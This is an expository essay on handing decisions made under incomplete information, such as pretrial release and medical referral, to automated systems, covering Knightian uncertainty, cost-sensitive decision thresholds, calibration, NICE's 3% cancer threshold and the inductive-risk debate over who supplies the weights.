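# Delegating decisions under incomplete information and a known risk of error to automated systems

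## How deciding under incomplete information differs from optimising

Courts, hospitals and many other institutions have to make decisions before they have all the facts. A judge releases or jails a person who has not yet stood trial. A doctor starts treatment before the diagnosis is certain, and a defibrillator delivers or withholds a shock based on a few seconds of heart rhythm. Any person or system making such decisions will be wrong in some share of cases, and often someone has measured that share. Delegating such a decision means letting an automated system make all or part of it in place of a person. Critics of delegation argue that decisions need human judgement precisely because facts are missing. Defenders reply that people also make mistakes, and that the decision should go to whichever method does less harm. Both arguments depend on how these decisions differ from those a computer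 can solve by calculation alone.

A depot dispatcher has to assign ten vans to ten delivery routes, one van to each. The dispatcher knows how far each van is from the start of each route and wants the pairing with the smallest total distance. A computer could try all 3,628,800 possible pairings, but standard methods find the best one without doing so. If a driver proposes a different pairing, the dispatcher can add up its distances and see how many kilometres longer it is than the best one.

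A judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial does not know what that person will do. According to *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024), the judge weighs the downsides of jail against the risk that the person, if released, will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. The judge cannot tell from the file which of these, if any, will happen. If the judge releases the person, the court will find out whether he came back, but if the judge detains him, nobody will ever find out what he would have done, because, as *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) notes in a study of release decisions in New York City, a defendant in detention cannot commit pretrial misconduct. A decision to release also does not always free the defendant. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a randomised trial in Utah,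 uses "release" for a judge's decision not to require cash bail, and warns that the defendant may stay in jail anyway, for instance because the arrest broke the terms of release on an earlier charge.

### Judging the method, not the outcome

The dispatcher's pairing can be judged by its total distance. A release decision has no such score, because a sound decision can turn out badly and a careless one can turn out well. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people with a certain record return to court without incident, and that this is reason enough to release them. A judge who releases a hundred of them should expect five releases to go wrong, even if the reasoning was just as good in those cases as in the rest. The decision analyst Ward Edwards called every real decision a bet and said that its evaluation must "depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

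People find this hard to apply. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the decision higher in the successful version 44.3% of the time and higher in the failed version 9.3% of the time. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023),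 a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, reports in its title that the effect held.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence of how good a decision was. If an evaluator cannot tell what the decider knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Outcomes over a series of similar decisions also help to show what the probabilities are. One released defendant who commits a robbery therefore reveals little about the judge's method, but if 20 in every 100 releases go wrong when the method was expected to produce five, there is good reason to doubt it. The same standard has to apply to a machine, whose single worst mistake or best call is poor evidence of how well it decides.

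### Degrees of not knowing

Four terms describe how much a decider knows. Under complete information, the decider knows everything relevant to the choice, so calculation can in principle find the best option. The dispatcher is in this position. Under risk, the decider knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities but not which outcome will occur, as with a fair die. Under ambiguity, the decider knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the decider does not know all the possible outcomes.

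The distinction between risk and other kinds of uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" for uncertainty that someone can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can. Knight illustrates the difference with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to every black one, so for him the chance of drawing red is 75%. Another knows only that the urn holds both colours. In present terms, the first man faces risk and the second faces ambiguity. Knight says that if the second man has to bet, he must act as though the chances were even.

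For a single draw, both men have a number to act on, and Knight grants that in an isolated case it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. It does make a difference over many cases, because somebody who knows the proportions can predict quite accurately what a thousand draws will bring, if each ball goes back into the urn. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* calls this converting uncertainty into "effective certainty", in a passage that *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper of the Reserve Bank of Australia, quotes at length. Insurers rely on this, and a court system that handles a hundred thousand arrests a year can likewise plan for its errors. But the person under arrest has only one case, and Knight himself makes an exception to the reasoning from groups where a person's whole fortune or life is at stake.

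Knight's "uncertainty" covers both ambiguity and deep uncertainty, and he says little about how they differ. He comes closest when he lists, in passing, events so unexpected that failing to foresee them could not fairly be called an error of judgement. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, distinguish the two more clearly. They use "ambiguity" when probabilities are unknown but could in principle be found out, and reserve "uncertainty" for ill-defined situations in which the future states and consequences are themselves neither known nor knowable.

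Knight sorted probabilities into three kinds: those that follow from general principles, as with dice; those that come from counting past cases, as with house fires; and estimates, made where there is no group of similar cases to count, as when a manufacturer decides whether to enlarge his works. He also insisted that these kinds differ only by degree, since nothing is wholly unique or wholly like anything else. Anyone can form a group by accepting a loose enough idea of similarity. A statistical tool for pretrial release groups the arrested person with past defendants who share certain recorded features, and so turns an estimate about him into a frequency about them. How far the release decision then counts as one under risk depends on how much this grouping leaves out.

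### Small worlds, picnics and chess

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty has a similar built-in limit, which its founder pointed out. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, describes a decision by its acts, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states (good or rotten) and three acts give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to five ruined eggs. Using the saucer lets the cook check the egg before adding it to the others, but the saucer then has to be washed.

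If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, Savage adds that question to the list of states, which makes four instead of two. This works for any doubt the cook can think of, but not for the possibilities that have not occurred to anyone, which is where deep uncertainty begins.

In the approach Savage called "look before you leap", a person surveys every state and every plan in advance, then chooses once. He wrote that applying it to a whole life is "utterly ridiculous", because no human being could carry out the survey. It works only in what he called small worlds, and he gave planning a picnic and playing chess as examples of activities that lie beyond it even after drastic simplification. His stated objection was to the size of the task, and he did not mention missing probabilities in that remark. Benk and Sokol restate it loosely when they report that Savage thought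 it ridiculous to apply the theory in situations of uncertainty.

Chess seems an odd example of a large world at first, because the board is in plain view and the rules fix the result of every move. It counts as a small world in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), written by Savage's son, which takes a small world to be one whose possibilities someone could enumerate. *Making decisions in large worlds* takes a small world to be one where looking before leaping is always feasible, and chess fails that test because the calculation is too long. What a player does not know about a position resembles what a person does not know about the distant digits of pi, which, as Savage observes, anyone could discover "by thinking sufficiently hard". Planning a picnic also involves too many possibilities to work through, but it depends as well on facts that no amount of thinking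 will supply, such as the weather.

Planning a delivery route can pose the same problem as chess. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so a dispatcher may have to settle for a very good route instead of the best one. A faster computer or a better method helps with this kind of problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) defines a world as small or big by the number of possible states divided by the number of memory states available to the decider, so the same problem can be big for a person and small for a machine. In big worlds, the best strategy can be to ignore some states. But Leung's decider has the full list of states from the start, so the measure captures the difficulty of chess and not deep uncertainty. In the case of the arrested person, more computing power can extract more information from his file, but the file does not show whether he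 will appear in court in March.

Somebody also has to choose the small world before any calculation starts. In Savage's account, a small world comes from a larger one by neglecting distinctions. He could give no rules for choosing one and thought it might be "a matter of judgment and experience". A pretrial tool that records only whether a defendant appeared in court treats a man who fled the state the same as a man whose bus broke down. That may be a sensible simplification, but it is still a decision, and the tool's designers made it before the judge saw a score.

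### Two errors and a rate

Put in Savage's form, with the acts reduced to two and the states to two, the release decision has four possible results.

| | Would have returned without a new offence | Would have missed court or offended |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | False positive | Correct detention |
| Release | Correct release | False negative |

A false positive is acting on a case that did not call for action, and a false negative is failing to act on one that did, so both terms depend on which action is meant. In the table, the action is detention, as in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026), which simulates alerts that warn judges of high-risk defendants and counts over-detention as the harm from a false alarm. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* treats release as the action, so its false positives are people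 judges released who would go on to offend. The false-positive rates in the two papers therefore measure opposite mistakes and should not be compared directly.

A known error rate is the share of wrong decisions measured on past cases and expected to hold for new ones. The rate alone conveys little about how good the decisions are. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 arrested people would miss court or offend if released. A tool recommends detaining 150 people, including 60 of those 100. It makes 90 false positives and 40 false negatives, an error rate of 13%. Releasing everyone would produce 100 false negatives, an error rate of 10%. Whether the tool is worse than releasing everyone depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed court date or a new crime, so a rule for when to detain has to weight each of these harms.

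The definition also involves both counting past errors and expecting the count to hold for new cases. Counting is an empirical job, though a hard one here, because nobody observed how the false positives would have behaved if released. Knight pointed out that confidence in past proportions always rests on a further judgement that any remaining variation between cases is due to chance. If the police change whom they arrest, or the court starts sending reminders by text message, that judgement may become wrong while the published rate stays the same. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accordingly ties the success of algorithms to stable, well-defined situations.

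### Four ways to divide the work

"Letting a machine decide" can describe at least four arrangements. In the one that delegates least, the machine advises and a person decides. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool for pretrial hearings, works this way. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a report for randomly selected cases. The report contained three risk scores, the nine factors behind them and an overall recommendation, and the judge then made the decision.

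A machine can also decide subject to a veto, meaning that its decision takes effect unless a person replaces it with a different one. This looks close to advice, and Benk and Sokol argue that when a tool offers a single answer for the user to accept or reject, the system is in effect already making the choice. The two still differ in practice when the person does nothing, because a recommendation needs approval to take effect and a decision subject to veto does not. If nobody reviews the decisions, the process is effectively fully automated.

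The machine may decide some cases and pass the others to a person. A court, for example, might let a system release everyone with a very low score and send the rest to a judge. The machine may also decide every case, as routing software does for many vans. Evidence about one arrangement does not apply to another without further argument. *Triage Score*, for example, compares judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone. A good result for the tool alone would not show how well judges would use a veto.

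Choosing among these arrangements is what Benk and Sokol, following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, call a second-order decision, meaning a decision about how to make other decisions. An institution makes it before seeing the cases it will apply to, which is another reason to assess the method over the whole run of cases.

Delegating a decision to an automated system raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the institution can delegate it, which depends on whether the system's decisions would be good enough, given the harm that errors do and the record of the people it would replace. The second is whether the institution should delegate it, which depends on whether good results are sufficient. Suppose two court officials agree that a tool would make 100 errors in every 1,000 cases where the judges now make 130, and that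 its errors are no more serious. One official wants to adopt it. The other refuses, because she thinks that a person facing jail is owed a decision by somebody who can answer for it. A larger study would not settle their disagreement, since they already accept the same figures. Her objection would hardly matter if the tool's decisions were worse than the judges', because the court would already have reason enough to keep the judges, but it needs a separate answer when the tool's decisions are better.

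## How a known error rate becomes a decision rule

A court that knows a tool's error rate still has to decide when to act on its output. In the invented pretrial example, using the tool on a thousand people would needlessly detain 90 and prevent 60 missed court dates or offences that would happen if everyone were released. The tool does less harm than releasing everyone only if those 60 failures are, on average, more than one and a half times as bad as a needless detention. Decision theory turns the same comparison into a rule for a single case.

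### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a decider can act or hold back, and let p be the probability that the case calls for action. Let A be the harm of a false positive and B the harm of a false negative, each compared with the result of the correct decision. A and B can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that costs need not be money, and mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

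Acting is a mistake only if the case did not call for it, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × A. Holding back is a mistake only if the case did call for action, so its expected loss is p × B. Acting has the smaller expected loss when

(1 − p) × A < p × B.

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + B). Dividing by A + B then gives the rule, which is to act when

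p > A / (A + B).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, it falls to 20%, and if a false positive is four times as bad, it rises to 80%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. A hospital can therefore set its threshold by deciding how many unnecessary treatments it would accept to avoid one missed diagnosis, without putting a price on the missed diagnosis.

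The rule can require acting as if something is true when it is probably false. In Elkan's example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine. He supposes that refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance plus the 2% of the payment it would have earned. Approving a fraudulent one costs the whole amount and forgoes a $20 benefit from catching the fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $2,000 payment if it is above 2.9%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the general method, which gives each record its own threshold when costs differ between records.

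The rule comes from statistical decision theory, which compares actions by their expected losses. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) recommended the theory to doctors for choosing cut-offs for diagnostic tests, and Pauker and Kassirer developed it into a method for deciding on treatment, based on the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and the net harm of treating one who does not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited* that, under this method, a doctor with no further tests to order should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). This is the formula above, with the net harm as A and the net benefit as B.

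Doctors reason similarly without the algebra. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Often a doctor can also order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should order the test and let its result decide. Both thresholds depend on the treatment and on how reliable and how risky the test is. Savage's cook faces the same choice with the sixth egg. Breaking it into a saucer first is a test,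 and it is worth the extra washing up only if the cook is unsure enough about the egg.

### Trading one error for the other

Many medical tests and risk tools produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the result counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Lowering the cut-off makes more ill people and more healthy people test positive, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Raising it does the reverse. Only a better test or more information about each patient can reduce missed cases and false positives at the same time.

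The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, had to consider where to set the cut-off for the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test, which doctors use to look for prostate cancer. Its *Suspected cancer* guideline records the committee's view that a lower fixed cut-off would detect more cancers but would also lead to unnecessary biopsies and overtreatment in some age groups.

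An invented example shows how to choose between two cut-offs. A clinic tests 10,000 people, of whom 500 are ill and 9,500 are healthy. Setting 1 has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, so it misses 50 ill people and flags 950 healthy ones. Setting 2 uses a lower cut-off on the same test and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. The table gives the losses, counting one false positive as one unit.

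| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 50 | 25 |
| False positives | 950 | 1,425 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Loss if a false negative is 30 times as bad | 2,450 | 2,175 |
| Loss if a false negative is 5 times as bad | 1,200 | 1,550 |

Moving from Setting 1 to Setting 2 adds 475 false positives and removes 25 false negatives, for a net increase of 450 errors. The two settings do equal harm if missing an ill person is 475 / 25 = 19 times as bad as flagging a healthy one. Setting 2 is therefore the better choice if missing an ill person is 30 times as bad, despite the extra errors, but not if it is only five times as bad.

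The threshold formula gives the same figure. Lowering the cut-off brings in 500 extra people, 25 of them ill, so their average probability of illness is 5%. With a ratio of 19 to 1, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. At any higher ratio, the threshold is below 5%, and flagging these 500 people as a group is worthwhile.

As in the pretrial example, never acting would produce the fewest errors. If the clinic told everyone they were healthy, it would be wrong about only 500 people, but the loss would be 15,000 at a ratio of 30 to 1 and 2,500 at 5 to 1.

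The best setting also depends on how common the disease is. If the clinic moves to a district where only 100 people in 10,000 are ill, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, Setting 1 produces 10 false negatives and 990 false positives, while Setting 2 produces 5 false negatives and 1,485 false positives. The break-even ratio rises from 19 to 99. A clinic that counts a missed illness as 30 times as bad as a false positive should therefore switch from Setting 2 to Setting 1, even though the test and the clinic's view of the harms haven't changed.

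### Calibration

The threshold formula needs a probability, but the scores that tools produce are not always usable as probabilities. A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome happens. For example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% chance of illness should turn out to be ill. Nobody can check this from a single case. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained on eight of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast probability was between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

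Errors of this kind can put cases on the wrong side of the threshold. If a missed illness is 30 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3.2%. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients a 2% chance of illness, but five of them are ill. A clinic that trusts the tool will treat none of them, and the five missed illnesses will be as bad as 150 unnecessary treatments. Treating all 100 would have led to only 95 unnecessary treatments.

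A tool can make this mistake and still rank people well from low to high risk. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random person who has the outcome scores higher than a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, cites a systematic review in which six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, and notes that very few validation studies of such tools report calibration. A court that knows only the AUC has evidence that people with high scores offend more often than people with low scores, but it does not know whether 10% of the people who score 10% offend, so it cannot tell what actual risk a 10% threshold corresponds to.

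Developers can often repair poor calibration by comparing the tool's scores with the outcomes of past cases that they did not use to build it, then working out a correction that converts each score into a more accurate probability. Alternatively, they can leave the scores alone and look for the cut-off that gives the smallest loss on past cases. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. However, Silva Filho and colleagues note that developers must repeat the search whenever the costs or the mix of cases change. With calibrated probabilities, they only need to put new values of A and B into the formula when the costs change.

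If the disease becomes more or less common, the clinic must correct the probabilities themselves. Elkan derives the correction, assuming that ill people still look like the ill people in the old data and healthy people like the healthy ones. The clinic multiplies each patient's odds of illness by the new odds in the population and divides by the old odds. A patient with a 20% chance of illness in the district where 500 in 10,000 people are ill would have about a 4.6% chance in the district where 100 in 10,000 are.

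However, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. If half the people with a score of 20% have a 5% risk and the other half have a 35% risk, the score is perfectly calibrated. But a clinic that treats people only above a threshold of 25% would treat none of them, which is the wrong choice for the half with a 35% risk.

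### Where the costs come from

Given a calibrated probability p and the two harms, applying the rule takes one division and one comparison, which a machine can do the same way for every case. Incomplete information therefore does not by itself prevent an institution from automating a decision, because the rule already accounts for uncertainty through p. A critic who thinks missing facts call for human judgement has to show something more, such as that nobody can estimate p well enough. That may be true under ambiguity or deep uncertainty, even though a tool can still produce a percentage. The two-way rule also forces a decision in every case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) counts this against the rule when the prediction is very uncertain, though a designer can add the option of passing the case to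 a person.

The harms, however, do not appear in any record of past cases. In the clinic example, the same data from 10,000 people support Setting 1 if a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, and Setting 2 if it is 30 times as bad. Testing another million people would give more precise figures for sensitivity and specificity but would not determine that ratio. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

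Past decisions imply a ratio, but it may not be the right one. If doctors have always treated patients above 10% and nobody below, the formula implies that they regarded a missed illness as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. They may have weighed these harms badly or never thought about them. If nobody chooses a ratio, the system will usually still apply one. As Elkan notes, standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both errors are equally bad.

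Two patients with the same test result may also need different thresholds. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 1% of those who take it, the disease seriously harms 20% of those who have it, and the drug halves that risk. Under a formula from Djulbegovic and colleagues, a patient who considers the bleeding as bad as the harm from the disease should take the drug if the probability of disease is above 10%. For a patient who considers the bleeding twice as bad, the threshold is 20%. If both have a 15% chance of the disease, only the first should take the drug. Djulbegovic and colleagues suspect that leaving out such preferences is one reason calculated thresholds often look implausible compared with those doctors use. Another reason, they think, is that users sometimes count the same event twice. For example, if a patient has already had a blood clot, a second clot may be counted both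 as the disease and as the harm it does.

Some institutions set their thresholds openly. In 2015 NICE based its guideline for suspected cancer on the positive predictive value of symptoms, which is the share of patients with a given symptom, or combination of symptoms, who have cancer. It set 3% as the level at which a family doctor should refer an adult for urgent investigation. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had corresponded to a risk below 5%, and the committee wanted a lower figure to improve diagnosis. It also considered the expense and clinical drawbacks of referring more people. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people in England eligible for urgent investigation* describes these as the danger of overwhelming clinical services and over-investigating patients.

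By the formula, a 3% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. This ratio is calculated from the threshold and is not NICE's own figure. NICE later described its approach as consensus-based and pragmatic. The exceptions to the 3% level also fit the formula. NICE made recommendations for children and young people at lower levels of risk, without naming a number, which makes sense if a missed cancer does more harm to a child. It did not apply the threshold to tests routinely available to family doctors, such as blood tests and chest X-rays, where an unnecessary test is less of a burden than an unnecessary specialist referral.

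An opinion article in Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, complained that the panel had given no cogent argument for a 3% threshold based on simple combinations of symptoms when more sophisticated ways of assessing risk existed. A decade later, Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) asked in the title of an article whether it was time to rethink the thresholds. NICE still applied 3% when it revised its advice on unexplained weight loss in April 2026. The committee relied on a single study, in which at least 3% of patients aged 60 and over with this symptom had cancer, and added an age limit to the recommendation. It compared the probability from the study with the 3% threshold that an earlier committee had agreed on in 2015.

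## What human judgement is said to contribute

By the time a family doctor applies NICE's 3% threshold to a patient, a committee has already weighed missed cancers against unnecessary referrals. No amount of test data could have done that for it. Critics of delegation can build an argument on this point:

1. When information is incomplete, a decider can go wrong in more than one way.
2. Choosing between the possible errors means weighing the harm each would do.
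3. Data do not supply the weights. People do.
4. Therefore no institution can fully automate the decision.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) illustrates the first two steps with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is genuine or fraudulent, it can decide without knowing how much better the right choice is. It needs to know this when it is unsure, because it then has to compare the harm of refusing a genuine payment with the harm of approving a fraudulent one.

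Some decisions don't require weighing harms. If a patient has one of two infections and the same cheap antibiotic cures both, the doctor can prescribe it without knowing which infection it is. When harms do need weighing, rough weights can be enough. Suppose one doctor thinks a missed illness is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment and another thinks it is 30 times as bad. The first would treat a patient whose chance of illness is above about 17%, and the second would treat above about 3%. They disagree about a patient with a 10% chance, but not about one with a 1% or a 40% chance. A better test that moves more patients towards 0% or 100% leaves fewer cases for them to disagree about.

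The third step needs care because data can describe what people value. A hospital could survey its patients and find that most would accept ten unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed cancer. But those answers come from people, and someone still has to decide whether the hospital should use the majority's ratio, the average or each patient's own.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a scientist can establish the facts and leave every value judgement to someone else. If so, a machine could do the factual part of a decision without anyone's values affecting it.

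Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments because part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He found the same choice in statistics, where a researcher who picks a 5% significance level is choosing how much risk of one kind of error to accept.

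Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the answer may suit the vet or the doctor but not both. Always applying the strictest standard would force the vet to reject vaccine that is good enough for the monkey. The scientist can avoid the conflict by giving both of them the probability and letting each weigh the consequences of error, or by making a separate decision for each use.

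Jeffrey divides the work as the threshold formula does, so that a tool can supply the probability p and somebody else supplies the harms A and B. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that anyone who reports that the probability is p has already accepted the hypothesis that it is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like science as people know it, since electrodynamics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

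Later philosophers have developed Rudner's side of the argument under the name "inductive risk", the risk of error in drawing a conclusion that the evidence does not guarantee. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) summarises their answers to Jeffrey. Heather Douglas argued that scientists also take this risk when they accept data, methods and interpretations. Daniel Steel added that every probability depends on choices of this kind. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's chance of cancer at 4% may rest on its developers' assumption that past patients who never came back were healthy. If that assumption is wrong, the 4% is too low, and some patients will miss treatment. Eric Winsberg made a similar case about climate models, though Wendy Parker replied that he exaggerated how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty.

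Karaca applies the argument to machine-learning systems that sort cases into two classes. In his example, a bank trains a system on past loans to separate low-risk from high-risk applicants. The developers have to set a penalty for each kind of error before training starts. Two banks with the same records will get different systems if one is keen to lend and sets a higher penalty for turning away a good customer, while the other is cautious and sets a higher penalty for lending to a bad one.

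This is a problem for Jeffrey's division of labour, because the system in Karaca's example only accepts or rejects applicants. It gives no probability to which someone else could apply different weights. But the developers could instead build a system that produces calibrated probabilities. Karaca partly agrees with Jeffrey. He thinks measuring how well a system's predictions match the test data involves no social values, but deciding whether the match is good enough for a particular use does.

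Even a finding about whether prediction works can carry inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a prediction challenge whose scores suggest that people's life outcomes are only weakly predictable. Policymakers who wrongly accept this conclusion may miss more effective policies, while those who wrongly believe that outcomes are highly predictable may waste public money and harm the people they meant to help.

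Researchers still disagree about how far values shape the design of a system. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, examines the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's argument that algorithms are thoroughly value-laden. One of her examples is a program that recognises human shapes, which needs to be more accurate if it stops a car from hitting people than if it switches on an office light. Sterkenburg thinks some arguments of this kind are hasty, because designers also have good technical reasons for many of their choices. But he agrees that other value judgements are unavoidable. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, similarly concludes that designing tools to predict reoffending requires people to make trade-offs that reflect values.

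All this supports the third step of the argument against delegation and extends it, since people's values may affect the probability as well as the weights. It gives much less support to the fourth step. Sterkenburg locates the values in the choices engineers make when they design an algorithm, and those choices come before the system handles its first case. The debate about inductive risk shows that people have to take part in building the system, but not that a person has to decide each case.

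### Fixing the weights in advance

Full automation means only that no person decides the individual case. A hospital committee can set a threshold in advance, as NICE's committee did, and have a machine apply it to every patient. The first three steps would all be true even though the decision was fully automated. To reach the fourth step, critics need the further premise that people cannot settle all the weights beforehand.

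This premise has some merit. For example, a drug may sometimes cause a slight hand tremor. The committee treats the tremor as a minor harm, which is right for most patients but not for a professional violinist. She may not have thought about how bad a tremor would be until the doctor mentions it. The committee could add an exception for violinists, but the same problem would arise with surgeons, watchmakers and people in other occupations it had not considered.

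Agrawal and colleagues, who are economists, model this problem. They use "prediction" to mean estimating which state of the world the decider is in, and "judgement" to mean working out how good or bad each action would be in that state. This is narrower than the usual sense of human judgement, which also includes assessing the facts. The decider chooses between a safe action, which has the same known payoff, S, in every state, and a risky action, whose payoff is either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. The decider does not know which payoff the risky action has in a given state until somebody has exercised judgement. Before then, the probability that the payoff is R in any state is v.

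In one discussion of radiology, a biopsy is the safe action and leaving a mass alone is the risky one. Suppose the mass is equally likely to be either of two types. With invented numbers, a biopsy is worth 6 for either type. Leaving the mass alone is worth 10 or 0, and until somebody thinks through which, the two values are equally likely for each type.

| What the doctor has | Expected value of the best choice |
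|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | 6 |
| Prediction only | 6 |
| Judgement only | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

With neither prediction nor judgement, leaving the mass alone has an expected value of 5, so the doctor orders the biopsy, which is worth 6. A perfect prediction of the type changes nothing by itself, because the doctor still does not know whether leaving that type alone is worth 10 or 0. With judgement only, the doctor knows both values but not the type. Leaving the mass alone is better only if it is worth 10 for both types. The probability of this is one in four, so the expected value is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6 = 7. With both prediction and judgement, the doctor can leave the mass alone whenever that is right for the patient's type. That is the case half the time, so the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

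The table leaves out the time judgement takes. In the model, this delay reduces the value of whatever the decider finally does. Once the doctor knows the type, ordering the biopsy immediately yields 6, so thinking is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of its value of 8 remains after the delay. If a delay of a few minutes could kill the patient, the default is the better choice under the model.

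Judgement and prediction usually make each other more valuable in this model. With a prediction, the decider knows which state to think about and spends no effort on states that never arise. But if judgement is so quick that the decider would think through both states in advance anyway, making it even quicker reduces the benefit of a prediction.

### When there are too many cases to foresee

Designers can specify the payoffs in advance when the situations are few, or common enough to justify the effort. Agrawal and colleagues give self-driving vehicles as an example. They consider it relatively straightforward to describe what a car should do in different situations, so designers can program the response once a system can predict the car's surroundings.

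The number of situations can grow quickly, however. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient might affect how bad an error would be, there are more than a million combinations. A committee that spent one minute on each would need about two years without a break. In practice, it would write a formula that gives each fact a weight. The formula would cover every combination but could leave out interactions between facts. For example, a tremor and a career in music may each deserve little weight alone but much more together.

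Some situations are also easy to foresee but do not occur to anyone. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole on a buyer and a seller who could foresee that the price of oil might rise and link their contract price to it, but that possibility may not occur to them. They may also reasonably decide that an unlikely event is not worth the effort of planning for.

Agrawal and colleagues speculate that this leads to three groups of cases. The most common cases come up often enough for people to learn the best action and program it. The rarest are cases that the system cannot tell apart, where nobody can do better than a default, which a machine can apply. The third group falls between these two. The system can recognise these cases, but nobody has worked out the payoffs, so they go to a person. For example, a bank's system might correctly identify a large payment as a deposit to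 a foreign hospital when the bank has never considered how bad it would be to refuse one.

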